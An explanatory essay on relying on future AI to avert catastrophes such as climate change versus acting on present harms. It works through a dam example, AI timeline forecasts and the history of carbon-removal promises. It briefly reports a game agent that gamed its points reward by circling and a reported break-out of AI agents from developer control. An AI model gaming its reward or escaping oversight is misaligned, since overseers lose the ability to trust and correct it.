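# Counting on future AI to avert catastrophe, or acting on harms already present

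## What the two sides disagree about

Many developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and some of the investors and philosophers who write about it, expect future AI systems to provide ways to avert catastrophes, including climate change, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and the dangers AI itself may bring. Critics object that nobody should count on a technology that may arrive late or never, and that money and attention should go first to harms people already suffer. Defenders of AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, answer that research can be worth doing even when success is not guaranteed.

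### The official and the dam

Suppose an official is responsible for an old dam above a town. Her engineers put the chance that it bursts at 2% a year. She can spend her fixed budget now on drains and buttresses that would lower the chance to 1% a year, or hold the money for an AI system, still in development, which its makers expect to design a repair within ten years that removes the danger entirely. Over those ten years, the chance of a burst is about 18% if she waits (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and just under 10% if she builds the drains and buttresses now.

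Opponents of waiting argue that the AI system does not exist yet and may never work, or may work only after the dam has failed. The people living below the dam would then have borne the extra risk for nothing. On this view, the official should not put off a measure that works while waiting for the AI system.

A defender of research on the AI system can accept all of that and still think somebody should look for a better repair, even if the search will probably fail. The drains and buttresses still leave the town with a 1% chance of disaster each year, indefinitely, and only a better repair would end that risk.

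The critic and the defender can both be right, because they are talking about different acts. The critic objects to leaving the drains unbuilt, while the defender recommends funding AI research. If the official builds the drains and a research council funds the research, neither has grounds to object. They disagree when both projects need the same money or staff, and they then have to settle how much each should get.

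### Remedies for other dangers, and for the dangers of AI

An *AI-based safety solution* is something people expect AI systems to supply that would remove or reduce a danger, which may have nothing to do with AI. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the *New York Times* interviewer Ezra Klein that the world would burn a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years, and that anyone who wanted to turn a corner on climate change should "lean into AI". Huang did not commit to a particular technology. *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026), Noah Gordon's reply to him in Jacobin, collects more specific hopes from others in the industry. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has wondered whether AI might deliver the perfect battery. Dario Amodei of Anthropic looks to carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat, and the investor Reid Hoffman to fusion power.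 Andrew Ng, a cofounder of the Google Brain laboratory, thinks AI could improve the science of cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a sufficiently advanced and well-behaved AI to cure diseases, counter new bioweapons and help governments avoid war. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

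The other kind of solution is to use AI to reduce the dangers of AI. Most proposals of this kind concern *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody checks. This is already difficult in small systems. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes an agent that developers trained to collect points in a racing game, assuming this would lead it to win the race. It instead learned to go round in circles collecting points. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines *misalignment* as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of the developers, the users, a particular community or society as a whole. Some developers hope to have AI systems do much of the work on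 this problem, an approach called automated alignment research.

The two kinds of risk should be kept separate because one person can take opposite attitudes to them. Huang is relaxed about the climate but strict, at least in words, about AI systems that escape their developers' control. *Don't ship the product* (Dina, 2026) reports from the same interview that he treated a recent break-out by OpenAI's agents as two engineering problems, containment and alignment. He called for protective measures now, without appealing to a smarter system later, and told laboratories not to ship products that aren't ready and to shut down if they have no way to contain their experiments.

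### Harms, deadlines and two kinds of risk

A *present harm* is damage that people are already suffering and that measures available now could reduce. Heat deaths in a city that could open cooled shelters qualify, but deaths from a disease that no available measure can prevent or ease do not. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, proposes a related distinction for AI in *Name it to tame it*. Actual harm is a risk that has materialised, and potential harm is the likelihood that damage will occur. An event in which an AI system leads to actual harm is an "AI incident", and a potentially harmful event is an "AI hazard". Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography and routine housing discrimination among the harms that AI tools already cause or make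 possible.

*Existential risk* is the chance of an event that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Much of the disagreement is between people who start from existential risks, which may not have hurt anybody yet, and people who start from present harms, which need not be existential.

A *deadline* is the latest time at which a solution must be working if the harm is to be avoided. For the dam, the deadline is the day it bursts, but the official knows only the yearly odds. Warming does its damage gradually, so a remedy that misses the mid-century targets can still prevent some of the later harm. AI developers affect their own deadline, because an alignment method has to be ready before somebody runs a system that could do catastrophic damage without it, and that day comes sooner if the laboratories hurry.

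*Background risk* is the chance of catastrophe in each year without a solution. For the town, this is the 2%. *Transition risk* is the one-off chance that introducing the solution causes a catastrophe, as when the repair crew cracks the dam. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) takes the distinction from Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, who called background risk "state risk". The post applies the distinction well beyond AI. A botched attempt to cool the planet could itself cause a catastrophe, and research that makes biology safer in the long run may make it more dangerous for a while.

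Each year of waiting adds another year of background risk, but it also gives engineers another year to reduce the transition risk. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who can have a dangerous operation today or wait for a more skilful surgeon, with a small chance of dying of the disease each day until then.

### Five attitudes to a solution that does not exist yet

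Critics and defenders of "counting on AI" often mean different things by the phrase. The important question is what happens to the protective measures already available.

- *Hoping.* Hassabis, wondering about the perfect battery, is hoping. Taken by itself, the thought costs nothing and leaves every other measure where it was.
- *Researching.* Here somebody pays for work that may produce the solution. Brookings wants most effort to go to more urgent problems, yet holds that research on misalignment "can and should continue".
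- *Keeping it as an option.* Somebody spends money or takes trouble so as to be able to use the solution later, without deciding now whether to use it. Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" has this shape. He suggests that, on many assumptions, developers should move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence) and then pause briefly before deploying it in full. During the pause they can still say no.
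- *Insuring with it.* The main measure goes ahead in full, and the solution stands by in case the measure falls short. A government would be insuring if it cut emissions on schedule and also paid for AI-assisted research on reflective particles, for use only if warming outran the cuts.
- *Relying on it.* This is leaving an available protective measure undone, or delaying it, because one expects a future solution. The official relies on the AI system if she holds back the money for the drains.

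The best-known real example of relying on future AI comes from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In 2024, an interviewer asked him whether the world could meet AI's energy demands and still keep pace with its climate goals. Schmidt granted that the energy needs would be a problem, but said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it" (ITPro, *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*; Invezz, *Former Google CEO prioritises AI investments over climate goals*, 2024). He would forgo an available measure, constraining AI's energy use, because he expects AI to solve the problem.

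Schmidt gave another reason as well, that the world would miss its climate goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it". Someone who believed only that might drop the constraint without expecting anything of AI, which would be giving up rather than relying on it. Reliance depends on why a measure was not taken, so an onlooker who sees only that it was not taken cannot tell whether anyone was relying on AI.

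One way to sort the attitudes is by what each person would do if they learned for certain that the solution would never arrive. The hoper would be disappointed and change nothing. The researcher would look for another project, and whoever was paying to keep the option open would stop paying. The insurer would keep the main measure and want a different backup. Only the person relying on the solution would have to hurry back to the work they had left undone, and it might be too late. Reliance can also be partial, as it would be if the official built half the drains.

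### Four questions that people run together

People who argue about relying on AI are usually arguing about at least four things, often in the same paragraph.

1. *Will the solution come at all?* This is a question about technology. For the dam, it is whether any AI system will ever design the repair.
2. *Will it come in time?* The answer depends on the deadline as well as on the technology, and on everything that has to happen between an invention and its use. Gordon thinks it possible that AI will help to produce extraordinary breakthroughs well before the middle of the century. His doubt is whether new technology will change politics fast enough to avert the worst of the warming.
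3. *Does expecting it weaken action now?* This one is about people and institutions. Scholars of climate policy speak of *mitigation deterrence* when the expectation of a future measure weakens or delays the measures already available. It can happen even if the solution later arrives on time, and it can fail to happen even if the solution is a fantasy.
4. *Who bears the loss if it fails?* The official may live on the hill. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, points out that Schmidt has a large stake in companies that build AI, and asks whether society should place the bet at all.

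An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone may be confident that future AI will avert catastrophe and still want to act on present harms, because she thinks the AI will come too late or because the people at risk never agreed to the gamble. A sceptic may think such AI is unlikely and still see no harm in the research, as long as nobody delays action on present harms because of it.

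People disagree about how large the dangers of AI are, as well as about how likely the remedy is to work. Bengio and colleagues write that some risks of advanced AI are already materialising, while others are more uncertain but could be severe. They call the resulting difficulty the "evidence dilemma", because policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

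### The main positions

- *Rely.* Schmidt takes this position on AI's energy use, and Huang comes close to it on the climate when he foresees much more fossil fuel in the next few years and recommends AI as the way out.
- *Research without relying.* McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, thinks superintelligence could reduce most other risks, but recommends work on AI safety and governance together with efforts to reduce every other source of existential risk.
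- *Present harms first.* Scientific American takes this view, as do Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, which puts suffering from existing and soon-to-exist technology foremost, and the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, which objects to letting a speculative AGI steer policy; Brookings agrees about the order of priority but wants alignment research to go on. Some who hold it add the distraction claim, which Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* puts in terms of power: talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the systems that control people's lives today.
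- *Do both.* Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue for this as volunteers who had helped to collect signatures for a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and who had heard, more than any other complaint, that it distracted from present harms.

Bostrom doesn't fit neatly into any of these positions. He argues that people alive today should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe for the benefits superintelligence could bring them. That claim is about how much risk to take in the transition to superintelligence, and someone could accept it and still act on present harms.

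## The argument against counting on a technology that does not yet exist

In *Don’t Wait for AI to “Fix” the Climate Crisis*, Heiman (2026) believes that AI can play a crucial role in the move to a greener planet. But she argues that trusting it to repair the climate is dangerous, because that trust gets in the way of measures people already know how to take. Slightly expanded, her argument has four premises and a conclusion.

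1. Nobody knows when the solution will arrive.
2. The danger has a deadline.
3. Arrival is not enough. The solution also has to work, and people have to put it in place before the deadline.
4. If it fails, nobody can go back and take the measures they skipped while waiting.
5. So the solution should not replace measures available now.

### The dam in numbers

The dam from the previous section can illustrate the argument with invented numbers. The wall has begun to weaken, and the engineers do not expect it to last more than 15 years. The official hopes that AI systems will invent a sealant that restores the wall's strength. She expects to wait ten years on average, and assumes that the chance of the sealant arriving in the next year stays the same for as long as it has not arrived. The chance that it arrives within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−t/10). For 15 years that gives 1 − e^(−1.5), or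 about 78%.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the sealant, once it exists, works on this wall, and an 80% chance that crews then install it in time. Combined with the 78% chance that the sealant is developed at all, the plan's chance of success is 0.78 × 0.70 × 0.80, or about 44%. The plan is therefore more likely to fail than succeed, even though each step is likely to go well.

Multiplying the figures is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The 80% must be the chance of timely installation for a sealant that works and has arrived before the deadline. An official who asks three experts separately and multiplies their answers assumes that the three outcomes are independent, which they probably are not. A sealant that arrives in year 14, for example, leaves only one year for installation. If installation always takes five years, the sealant has to arrive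 by year ten. The chance of that is 63%, and multiplying it by the 70% chance that the sealant works gives 44% again. The official's 80% is therefore roughly right if installation takes five years.

### When will it arrive?

The closest thing the official has to a delivery date is a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, and such forecasts differ by decades. They also concern only general abilities, so even a perfect one would leave her guessing about the chemistry of sealants.

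The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, revises its forecast dates every few months. Two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025, as FutureSearch recounts. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the pair's dates about a year and a half earlier. In August the group changed little and felt somewhat more confident, because three methods of estimation had given similar dates. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the dates much earlier. Lifland's median for an AI that could take over AI research moved from around 2030 to 2027, according to a comment of his reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

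The biggest reason was a report by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. Lifland and his coauthors took this to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% in even their most aggressive model.

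Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations remain significantly uncertain about what it means. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

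A broader panel expects a much longer wait. In an April and May 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median year among superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, was 2047.

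| Forecaster | Milestone | What counts as arrival | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
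| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI | A system on sale outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

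Different definitions explain part of the gap. A laboratory could have a Superhuman AI Researcher on its own servers for some time before any product on sale met the panel's standard of breadth and price. The panel was also forecasting opinion, since the question was whether more than half its members would agree that AGI existed. The AI Futures forecasters assume that nobody deliberately slows the work down, but the panel's question did not include that condition, and the panel answered months before METR published. Still, a Top-Expert-Dominating AI and the panel's AGI are close enough in ability that some of the twenty-odd years must come from disagreement about when such an AI will exist.

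Individual experts are also unsure. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, an earlier paper on the same panel, traced roughly half the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Hassabis told Axios in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. He has since shortened that to two or three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, and admits that he meant some of his urgent language to get the attention of governments and the public. Researchers also disagree about whether AGI already exists, so they are not going to agree on a date. In a small survey of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said AGI already existed and 3.9% said nobody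 could ever build it.

A good objection is that the technology may arrive soon even though its date is unknown, since most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he guessed that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, close to the 97% he had predicted for 2030. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class until about 2054. OpenAI claimed such a solution in September 2026, but mathematicians have not yet formally validated it.

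Forecasters have also sometimes expected AI to advance faster than it did. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions, and only one of the five it has settled came true. The failures included forecasts that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are weak evidence, but they fit Todd's finding that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, concluded that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable, and that they neither establish nor rule out that AGI will arrive soon.

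The official should probably shorten her ten-year estimate if she thinks the sealant depends on advanced AI, but this helps her less than she might expect. Even if she became certain that the sealant would arrive well before the deadline, raising her 78% to 100%, the probability of the whole chain would rise only from 44% to 56%. A forecast of AI cannot remove the remaining doubt about whether the sealant works and whether anyone installs it in time.

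### Dangers without a date

The argument works without a deadline, as long as the danger continues while people wait. It therefore survives the objection that there is no deadline, which is often correct because few dangers have a set date. In that case the official wants to know whether the sealant will come before the flood, and she can use a short formula to find out.

Let *s* be the yearly rate at which the solution arrives and *h* the yearly rate at which the harm strikes, both constant. In any short stretch of time, the chance of the sealant arriving is proportional to *s* and the chance of a burst is proportional to *h*. Whenever one of them finally happens, the chance that it was the sealant is

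s / (s + h).

We get the same answer by multiplying the chance that the sealant arrives at date *t*, *s*e^(−st), by the chance that the dam is still standing then, e^(−ht), and adding up the products over all dates.

With a mean wait of ten years, *s* is 0.10, and with a 2% yearly risk, *h* is 0.02. The probability that the sealant arrives in time is then 0.10/0.12, or 83%. If the official builds her drains and buttresses, which halve the risk, the probability rises to 0.10/0.11, or 91%, even though the laboratory is working no faster. The laboratory would have to double its speed to achieve the same increase, because the probability depends only on the ratio of the two rates.

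Acting now matters more when there is a delay between invention and use. If testing and installation take five years, the dam has to survive those years too, and the chance that it does is e^(−5h). The overall chance that the dam survives until the technology is installed is then 75% without the drains and 86% with them.

All this depends on assumptions that real cases will not fully meet. One is that the rates are constant, so an official who has waited nine years in vain still expects to wait another ten. If the wall is weakening, *h* rises and waiting is worse than the formula implies. If research is speeding up, *s* rises and waiting is better than the formula implies. The formula also assumes that the two processes are independent, which can be false in several ways.

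Spending on the drains may leave less money for the laboratory. In the example, *s* would have to fall by half, to 0.05, before the chance dropped back to 83%, so the drains can take a good deal of money before the town is worse off. The council may also neglect maintenance because it expects a sealant to save the town, which would raise *h*. This effect is called mitigation deterrence.

When the danger comes from AI itself, the same progress can raise both rates. If faster AI development doubles the yearly chance of finding an alignment method and also doubles the yearly chance of a catastrophe, the odds of which comes first stay the same, and the outcome comes sooner. Lifland and colleagues fear that the odds will get worse. They expect AIs that are better researchers than any human in 2027, think companies are not on track to align them, and call for a pause or a substantial slowdown.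 ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the industry to slow its work so that safety measures can catch up. Both proposals are meant to lower *h* while somebody works on *s*, which is also the official's reason for building drains.

### From a capability to a working safeguard

An enthusiast will say that the official is too gloomy about testing and installation, because once an AI outdoes top experts at everything, it could run the trials, plan the works and draft the contracts, and the rest would follow quickly. METR's findings give this some support. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in capabilities, although thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

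The best evidence against the enthusiast comes from work inside the AI companies. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and Naam thinks this makes them a poor guide to messier work. He compares benchmark-based projections with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their staff use AI. He finds that the systems succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The projected task lengths are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The 16-minute figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Part of the gap also arises because METR bases its task lengths on a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might need only a tenth as long.

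A gap of 33 times is about five doublings. In April the AI Futures forecasters estimated that METR's measure of task length was doubling about every four months, and at that pace real work would reach today's projections in under two years. Naam doubts that it will, because OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the projections did. Four months is a short period on which to base a trend, but if the enthusiast is right about software, these figures should show it, and they don't yet.

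An 80% success rate is also more acceptable for a draft than for a safeguard, because a programmer can throw away the one attempt in five that an assistant gets wrong. If a repair to the dam needed ten such tasks in a row, each with an independent 80% chance of success and nobody checking, it would succeed about one time in nine. People do check, but checking takes time. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report of a study in which AI coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human review absorbed the gain.

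The physical work is slower still. Heiman argues that even if somebody suddenly had the recipe for a hyper-efficient nuclear reactor, it would take decades to build the infrastructure and train the people to run it. She thinks the main obstacle to climate action is often rolling out existing solutions, which a new invention does not speed up. She may be underrating how much very capable AI could help with planning and construction, and she asserts "decades" without estimating it. But the forecasting record partly supports her. The predictions that proved too slow in Todd's review were mainly about test scores and company revenue. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly predicted that there would be no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

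### What waiting costs for good

The premise that nobody can recover the skipped measures is too strong. Suppose the official waits five years, learns that the sealant is hopeless, and builds her drains then. The chance of a burst over those five years was just under 10%, compared with just under 5% if she had built at once. If the wall is still standing, she can build the same drains she could have built at the start, and she may have earned interest on the money.

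A flood might not come before the technology does, but if it does come, the damage cannot be undone. When the harm is already happening, as with heat deaths in a city that has not opened its shelters, the city cannot hope to be lucky. People die each summer it waits, and no later invention can bring them back.

The fallback also takes time to build. In the version where the wall fails by year 15, if buttresses strong enough to hold it take six years to build, year nine is the last moment to change course. The official has a 41% chance of reaching that point without a sealant. If she does, there is a 45% chance that one arrives in the remaining six years, and about a 25% chance that it arrives, works and is installed in time, with the same allowances as before. She would have to give up on it then, perhaps while its makers were still telling her it was close. If a measure takes decades to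 roll out, as Heiman says of new energy systems, that moment comes almost at the start. So the premise holds in a narrower form. Some harm in the meantime is irreversible, and it can become too late to start a slow measure well before the deadline.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Even with the premises repaired, the conclusion needs a comparison of costs. In the sealant and flood example, the drains lower the chance that the flood comes first by 7.6 percentage points, from 16.7% to 9.1%. If the official weighs expected losses, the drains are worth building as long as they cost less than 7.6% of what a flood would destroy. Drains that protect a town full of people would easily meet that condition. Waiting may be sensible if the valley is empty or the measure costs nearly as much as the harm.

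A very short wait also changes the result, and it makes the strongest case for relying on AI. If the official expected the sealant in a year, so that *s* was 1, the drains would raise the chance of it arriving in time only from 98% to 99%. Someone who fully believed the shortest AI forecasts, and that working remedies would follow at once, could reasonably skip many slow and expensive measures.

Few people can justify that much confidence, because the forecasters disagree widely and often change their minds. Suppose the official thinks a one-year wait and a 25-year wait are equally likely. The drains add one percentage point if the wait is one year and 13 points if it is 25 years, when they raise the chance from 67% to 80%. The average gain is about seven points, nearly as much as when she expected to wait ten years. Even odds of a very early arrival barely weaken the case for building the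 drains, because they help most if the sealant is late.

thezvi applies much the same reasoning to plans for advanced AI. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks a plan that assumes more time than that is a bad one. A plan that needs the decisive events to happen in 2027, and has no fallback if they take longer, he thinks is bad as well.

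## Carbon removal as a precedent

Since the mid-2000s, many of the scenarios that inform climate policy have assumed that people will remove large amounts of carbon dioxide (CO₂) from the air later this century. When modellers began assuming this, hardly anyone removed CO₂ except by planting trees and managing soils, and that is still nearly true. Carbon removal is the best-documented case of planners counting on a future technology, and researchers have argued for ten years about whether relying on it weakened measures that were already available.

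*Carbon removal*, also called negative emissions, means capturing CO₂ from the atmosphere and storing it durably, for example in forests or underground. Removal can in principle reverse past emissions, whereas carbon capture and storage (CCS) at a power station can only prevent new ones, by catching the gas before it reaches the air.

### How later removals made room for emissions now

The amount of warming depends mainly on how much CO₂ people emit in total, so a temperature limit implies a rough carbon budget. In 2016 the world was emitting about 40 billion tonnes (gigatonnes, or Gt) a year, and at that rate a budget of 600 Gt would last 15 years. If a modeller assumes that later generations will remove 300 Gt, people can emit 900 Gt and still end up at 600, so the same budget lasts 22.5 years. If the removals never happen, people will already have emitted 300 Gt more than the budget allows.

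Most of these scenarios come from integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy use and the climate to find the cheapest way to meet a target. McLaren and Markusson (2020), in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, point out that discounting makes such models favour removing CO₂ later over cutting emissions soon. Discounting means counting a dollar spent in the future as less than a dollar spent today. If removing a tonne will cost $200 in 60 years, and the discount rate is 5% a year, the cost in today's terms is 200/1.05⁶⁰, or about $11. The cheapest plan then puts off any cut that costs more than $11 a tonne, as long as enough removal is available.

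Allowing for failure does not change the comparison much. If removal has a 50% chance of working, the cost per expected tonne removed is about $21, still far less than the $100 cost of cutting a tonne now. The calculation leaves out the damage if removal fails, and who suffers it.

Modellers relied most on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Plants take up CO₂ as they grow, a power station burns them, and engineers capture the gas and bury it. BECCS was easier to model than other kinds of removal. As emissions kept rising, assuming later removals also became almost the only way to make a model meet the target.

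### Five rounds of targets and promises

McLaren and Markusson see this as the latest round in a longer cycle. They divide the history of climate targets into five phases, each with its own way of stating the goal and its own promised technologies.

| Phase | How policymakers stated the target | Main technologies promised | What had come of them by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stabilise greenhouse gases at a safe level | Energy efficiency, forests, nuclear power | Britain completed only one more nuclear plant |
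| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts by a set date | Efficiency, switching fuels, CCS | Some efficiency and fuel switching, but CCS barely got beyond research facilities |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | A concentration of CO₂ in the air | CCS on fossil fuels, with BECCS appearing in scenarios | Negligible deployment |
| Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | A total budget of CO₂ | Carbon removal, mainly BECCS | Still mostly on paper |
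| Paris, 2015 | A limit on temperature | BECCS, machines that capture CO₂ from the air, other removals | Unproven at scale |

According to McLaren and Markusson, a technology first enters the models as a cheaper way to reach the target. Governments then delay other measures until the target can't be reached without it. They expect reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to be the next such technology, if politicians keep asking for scenarios that meet the Paris limits while the carbon budget runs out. They allow that scientists and modellers may make these promises sincerely, and that the delay may become visible only in hindsight.

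The "CCS-ready" power station is a clear example of reliance on future technology. Companies kept building fossil-fuel plants partly on the promise that carbon capture could be fitted later. Most of these plants never got the equipment, and their emissions went into the atmosphere.

The history as a whole is less conclusive than this example. Its national cases come mainly from Britain, and its promised technologies do not include solar panels and electric cars, which have spread very quickly. It also cannot show what governments would have done without the promises. McLaren and Markusson quote President Bush telling the Rio summit that the American way of life was not up for negotiation. A government with that attitude might have refused deep emissions cuts anyway, and used whatever technology was in the news as its excuse.

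### The life-preserver and the torrent

In October 2016 the climate researchers Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called dependence on carbon removal an "unjust and high-stakes gamble" in the journal *Science*. Klaus Lackner and colleagues objected in a letter, and Anderson and Peters replied. Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016) reprints the letter and the reply.

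Lackner and colleagues compared carbon removal to a life-preserver. They argued that throwing one to a drowning person might not save him, but it is better than doing nothing and isn't a gamble. They feared that calling carbon removal a gamble would lead people to dismiss a useful option when the remaining carbon budget was already tiny. Anderson and Peters replied that the world was letting someone jump into a raging torrent and telling them that a technology nobody had yet developed might save them.

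The two analogies start at different moments. In Lackner's, the victim is already in the water. This is a fair picture of the CO₂ people have already emitted, because looking for ways to remove it cannot have caused those emissions. In Anderson and Peters's, the person is still on the bank, and a promise of rescue may affect whether they jump. That is closer to the position of a government deciding how much to cut emissions.

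They disagreed less about research than a reader might infer from the analogies. Anderson and Peters supported research into carbon removal and even its possible deployment, but they wanted governments to plan emissions cuts on the assumption that it would not work at large scale, and to aim for a lower temperature if it did. Of the five attitudes described earlier, they accepted researching the solution and rejected relying on it. Markusson and McLaren, among the sharpest critics of technological promises, go further, writing that there is little or no hope of avoiding harmful climate change without significant carbon removal.

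The main dispute was over whether faith in carbon removal had delayed action. Lackner and colleagues said that Anderson and Peters had no evidence that it had. They argued that countries had failed to cut emissions because each hoped the others would pay, and that abandoning carbon removal would not change that. They added that removal might suffer less from this problem, since it requires money but no change in anyone's behaviour. This last point is weak, because a country that pays to remove a tonne shares the benefit with the whole world, just as it does when it cuts a tonne, and so has the same reason to let others pay.

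Anderson and Peters answered that scenarios without carbon removal use much less fossil fuel than scenarios with it. This shows that, in the models, a planner who stops assuming removals must cut emissions more to meet the same target. A real government in that position might cut more or might give up the target, and comparing scenarios can't show which it would do.

### Shue on passing the risk to others

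The philosopher Henry Shue objects to the gamble whatever the odds. People alive now benefit from cutting emissions less, but if removal fails, the loss falls on later generations, who had no say in the bet. Shue calls this a transfer of risk, and he thinks it is especially hard to justify when the people making the bet could avoid it by cutting emissions themselves. He adds that removal may succeed too late to undo all the damage. Removing the excess CO₂ after decades of overshoot would not bring back an ice sheet that had already collapsed.

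On this view, the torrent analogy understates the blame of the people on the bank. Someone who jumps because of a false assurance has at least decided to jump, but many of the people who would suffer from an overshoot haven't been born, so they are more like someone pushed in.

A defender of delay can reply that later generations will also inherit wealth that the extra emissions helped to produce, and may be better able to pay for the clean-up. This would be a good answer if the same people inherited both the wealth and the damage. McLaren and Markusson doubt this, because they expect much of the risk to fall on vulnerable people in poorer countries. The reply also does not address losses that money cannot repair.

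### The removals assumed and the removals delivered

The third edition of the field's main scientific assessment, *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden et al., June 2026), puts total removal at 2.2 Gt of CO₂ a year, about 5% of gross CO₂ emissions. Forests, soils and other established land-based methods account for 99.9% of it. Newer methods, including bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) and direct air capture, remove about 0.002 Gt a year.

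The assessment compares these figures with scenarios that hold warming to 1.5°C and assume very ambitious emission cuts. According to Carbon Brief's *The current state of carbon dioxide removal around the world*, removal in these scenarios rises fourfold, from 2.2 Gt a year now to 8.75 Gt by 2050. Countries have pledged 3.6 Gt for 2050. The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal's chapter *The CDR gap* explains that this comparison gives a lower bound on the shortfall, since scenarios with weaker near-term cuts generally need more removal later.

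The newer methods are furthest from the scale the scenarios need. They have grown by about 40% a year, a rate Edwards and colleagues call similar to that of successful technologies such as solar power. Five more years at that rate would take them from about 2 million tonnes a year in 2025 to 11 million in 2030. The scenarios need 70 million by then, which would require these methods to double every year. Projects now running or under construction would reach 8.4 million tonnes, and developers have recently built only a fifth of the capacity they planned.

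Demand for carbon removal is fragile too, even though the world's climate scenarios depend on the technology. Microsoft alone bought 82% of the credits sold for newer kinds of removal, and it has recently adjusted the pace of its buying.

It is too early to tell whether the bet has failed, because most of the removal is not due until the middle of the century. Edwards and colleagues think removal would have to grow very fast, but not at an unprecedented rate. They also find that emission cuts account for at least 80% of the progress to net zero in cost-effective scenarios that meet the Paris goal, so modellers did not leave everything to removal. But removal still has to supply the rest, and a ten-year delay in cutting emissions would raise both the peak temperature and the amount of removal needed.

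### Does expecting removal weaken action?

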